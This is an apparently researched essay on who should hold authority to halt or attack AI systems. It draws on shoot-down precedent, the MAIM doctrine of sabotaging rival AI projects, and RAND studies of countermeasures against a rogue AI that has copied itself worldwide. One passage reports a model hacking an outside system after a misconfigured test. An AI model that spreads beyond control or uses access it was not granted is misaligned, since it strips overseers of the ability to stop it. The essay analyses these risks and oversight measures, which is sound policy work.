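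If a junior engineer is authorized to halt a job, a senior one can still review the decision afterwards and reverse it. General Arnold relied on his superiors being able to do the same when he launched fighters on 11 September and sought permission later. Superiors can't reverse a shoot-down, so they have to review the decision beforehand, when there may be no time.

But switching a system off can become dangerous as people come to depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that shutdowns will become more disruptive as AI systems take over work in essential services and markets. Pausing a research model may inconvenience its developers, but turning off a model that helps run a power grid could kill people, even if someone restored it within the hour. Anyone deciding whether to turn off such a system would need evidence closer to what a shoot-down requires.

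### Attacks on a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to threaten rival states because the state that built it might dominate them or lose control of it. They argue that rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project before it was finished, and that the threat of sabotage could deter states from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

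Their sequence of responses starts with spying, then moves to secret tampering with the training of a model and open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The last steps are physical attacks on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and then wider hostilities.

Governments would decide whether to attack, possibly on weak evidence. Under the proposal, a state should expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That may deter a reckless government, but it also means that one mistaken rival is enough to start an attack. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of governments watching.

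From outside, a dangerous project may look much like a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to agreed limits. They also suggest off-switches that states would control jointly. Using one would be closer to a pause than to a missile strike, provided rivals trusted the switches to work.

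According to the paper, training runs are unpredictable even without software faults, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. For the same reason, a government whose run failed because of an ordinary fault might blame a rival and retaliate.

A president deciding whether to strike a foreign AI project would usually have far more time than one deciding whether to shoot down an airliner. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that do research speeding up progress tenfold, which would fit a decade of development into a year. The last steps might come faster, but the president would probably still have days or weeks to examine the evidence. There is therefore little reason to let a general order a strike alone.

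A strike could kill people working at the site and others nearby, and cut off service to anyone who relied on the same computers or power plant. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would protect neighbours from the strike itself, but it would not protect anyone from a war that began with it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the standoff would stay stable. It argues that better surveillance could make secret sabotage impossible and that defences against cyberattack could improve. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with. More efficient methods might later make large data centres unnecessary, so a government could also lose its obvious target.

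Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars, and they want states to agree not to do it. But this covers only protection against missiles. If defences against cyberattacks improved first, the milder responses would stop working, leaving the most dangerous ones. An air force would face the same problem if its fighters could still fire missiles but could no longer signal to, warn or divert an airliner.

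### Measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

A missile strike on one building would do little against an AI system that had already copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against such a system. The paper assumes the authorities have already established that the AI has spread across the world or soon will, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the survival of the US government.

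| Measure | Who would act | What would have to be true | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | The US president | The pulses hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it, and other nuclear powers do not retaliate | Anyone who depends on electricity, in many countries |
| Shutting down the internet | The US government, through network operators at home and abroad | The AI cannot find other routes | Users of hospitals, banks, transport and emergency services |
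| Releasing another AI to hunt the first | The US government | The hunter is strong enough to win and stays under control | Owners of the computers it enters, and everyone if it escapes control |

Vermeer finds serious weaknesses in all three. He estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take roughly 150 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows could reduce the pulse tenfold, and there is no practical way to learn the real effect without trying it. The operation would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other governments.

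An internet shutdown might be easier to arrange through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

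If the authorities knew where the AI was running, Vermeer would prefer a narrower response, such as cutting power to a group of data centres. He concludes that the global measures would probably fail, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis.

His scenario starts after the hardest question about evidence, who is responsible, has been answered. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that put this question to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and most of the rest analysts. The participants played senior advisers to the president. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible.

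Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they favoured a forceful response to an act of war, but if an AI had escaped human control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop it spreading, and a government could hardly do both. Fear of further attacks also made them more willing to act aggressively before they knew who or what was responsible. Officials on 11 September were in the same state of mind when they chased aircraft that nobody had hijacked.

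In the second round, the organisers told everyone that uncontrolled AI systems were to blame. A real government might wait much longer for an answer, or get the wrong one. A small example came in August 2026, when Meta, another large AI developer, disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article that Representative Ted Lieu's office posted online, reports that a testing company had misconfigured the test and left the model able to reach the internet. Someone who saw only the attack could have mistaken it for a deliberate one.

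The players did find that, whoever was responsible, it made sense to strengthen the defences of important infrastructure and isolate data centres that the attackers might have taken over. Officials could prepare these steps without first agreeing on a culprit.

The exercises show what experienced people think they would need, but they cannot show which response would work. Participants had two hours, and the organisers wrote the scenario specifically to explore a loss of control.

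### Whether to delegate the decision in advance

The history of shoot-down authority gives some support for delegating the power to act in AI emergencies. On 11 September the shoot-down order reached the air defense sector late and was too vague to apply. A company or government could avoid much of this delay and confusion by writing down beforehand who may halt which AI system, what signs justify a halt and who may restart the system.

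The RAND players asked for a plan of this kind. They did not know which systems the government could shut down separately, or which infrastructure it should disconnect first. Vermeer also thinks prior agreement would let local, regional and national authorities act quickly together, so that one country would not have to attempt worldwide action alone.

But the comparison is a poor argument for giving anyone similar authority over the drastic measures. Delegation to generals is meant to save minutes, and nobody could shut down the internet in minutes. Operators in many countries would have to cooperate, and nuclear explosions in space would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover. Skipping the president would save little of the total time and remove the last person able to stop a mistake.

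Shooting down a hijacked airliner ends the attack, although the wreckage may kill people. An AI with copies elsewhere might survive defensive action, so defenders could identify it correctly, cause harm, and still not stop it.

The bystanders also have a stronger complaint than the passengers on a hijacked aircraft. Supporters of a shoot-down can argue that the passengers would soon die anyway, but most people caught in a worldwide blackout might have survived if their governments had waited. The German dignity argument seems to count against knowingly killing the bystanders too. However, the Court left open what a state may do to prevent its own destruction, and Vermeer considers only threats on that scale.

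Authority over AI systems is harder to assign because private companies own most of them. An AI company usually has the best evidence about its model and the means to stop it, but stopping it would lose the company money and ground to competitors, whereas an air force general has no financial interest in the airliner. The RAND players expected the government to need information from the owners of affected networks, so a president could not delegate the whole decision to an officer. In August 2026 American lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but a government with such a switch would still depend on the company for much of the evidence.

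A supporter of delegation can accept most of this and reply that acting fast matters most earlier, while the AI is still on computers its developer controls. Vermeer's pessimism about the global measures strengthens that reply, since governments could be left without an effective response if no one halts the system in time. On this view, engineers and monitors need wide authority to halt a model, and presidents should keep the authority to attack.

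Critics can still object that people will misuse a power that seems harmless. A government could use secret evidence to shut down a company it disliked, and the Anthropic order shows how little outsiders might learn about the government's reasons. One answer is to make a halt expire after a few days unless a more senior authority reviews the evidence and renews it. This safeguard is possible because a halt can be reversed, unlike shooting down an airliner.

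Cutting the power to data centres is harder to classify because the harm depends on how large an area loses electricity. An engineer acting on a suspicion could reasonably cut power to one building that runs only research models and apologise later. Cutting power to a whole region could also leave hospitals without electricity and cause deaths that restoring the supply cannot undo.
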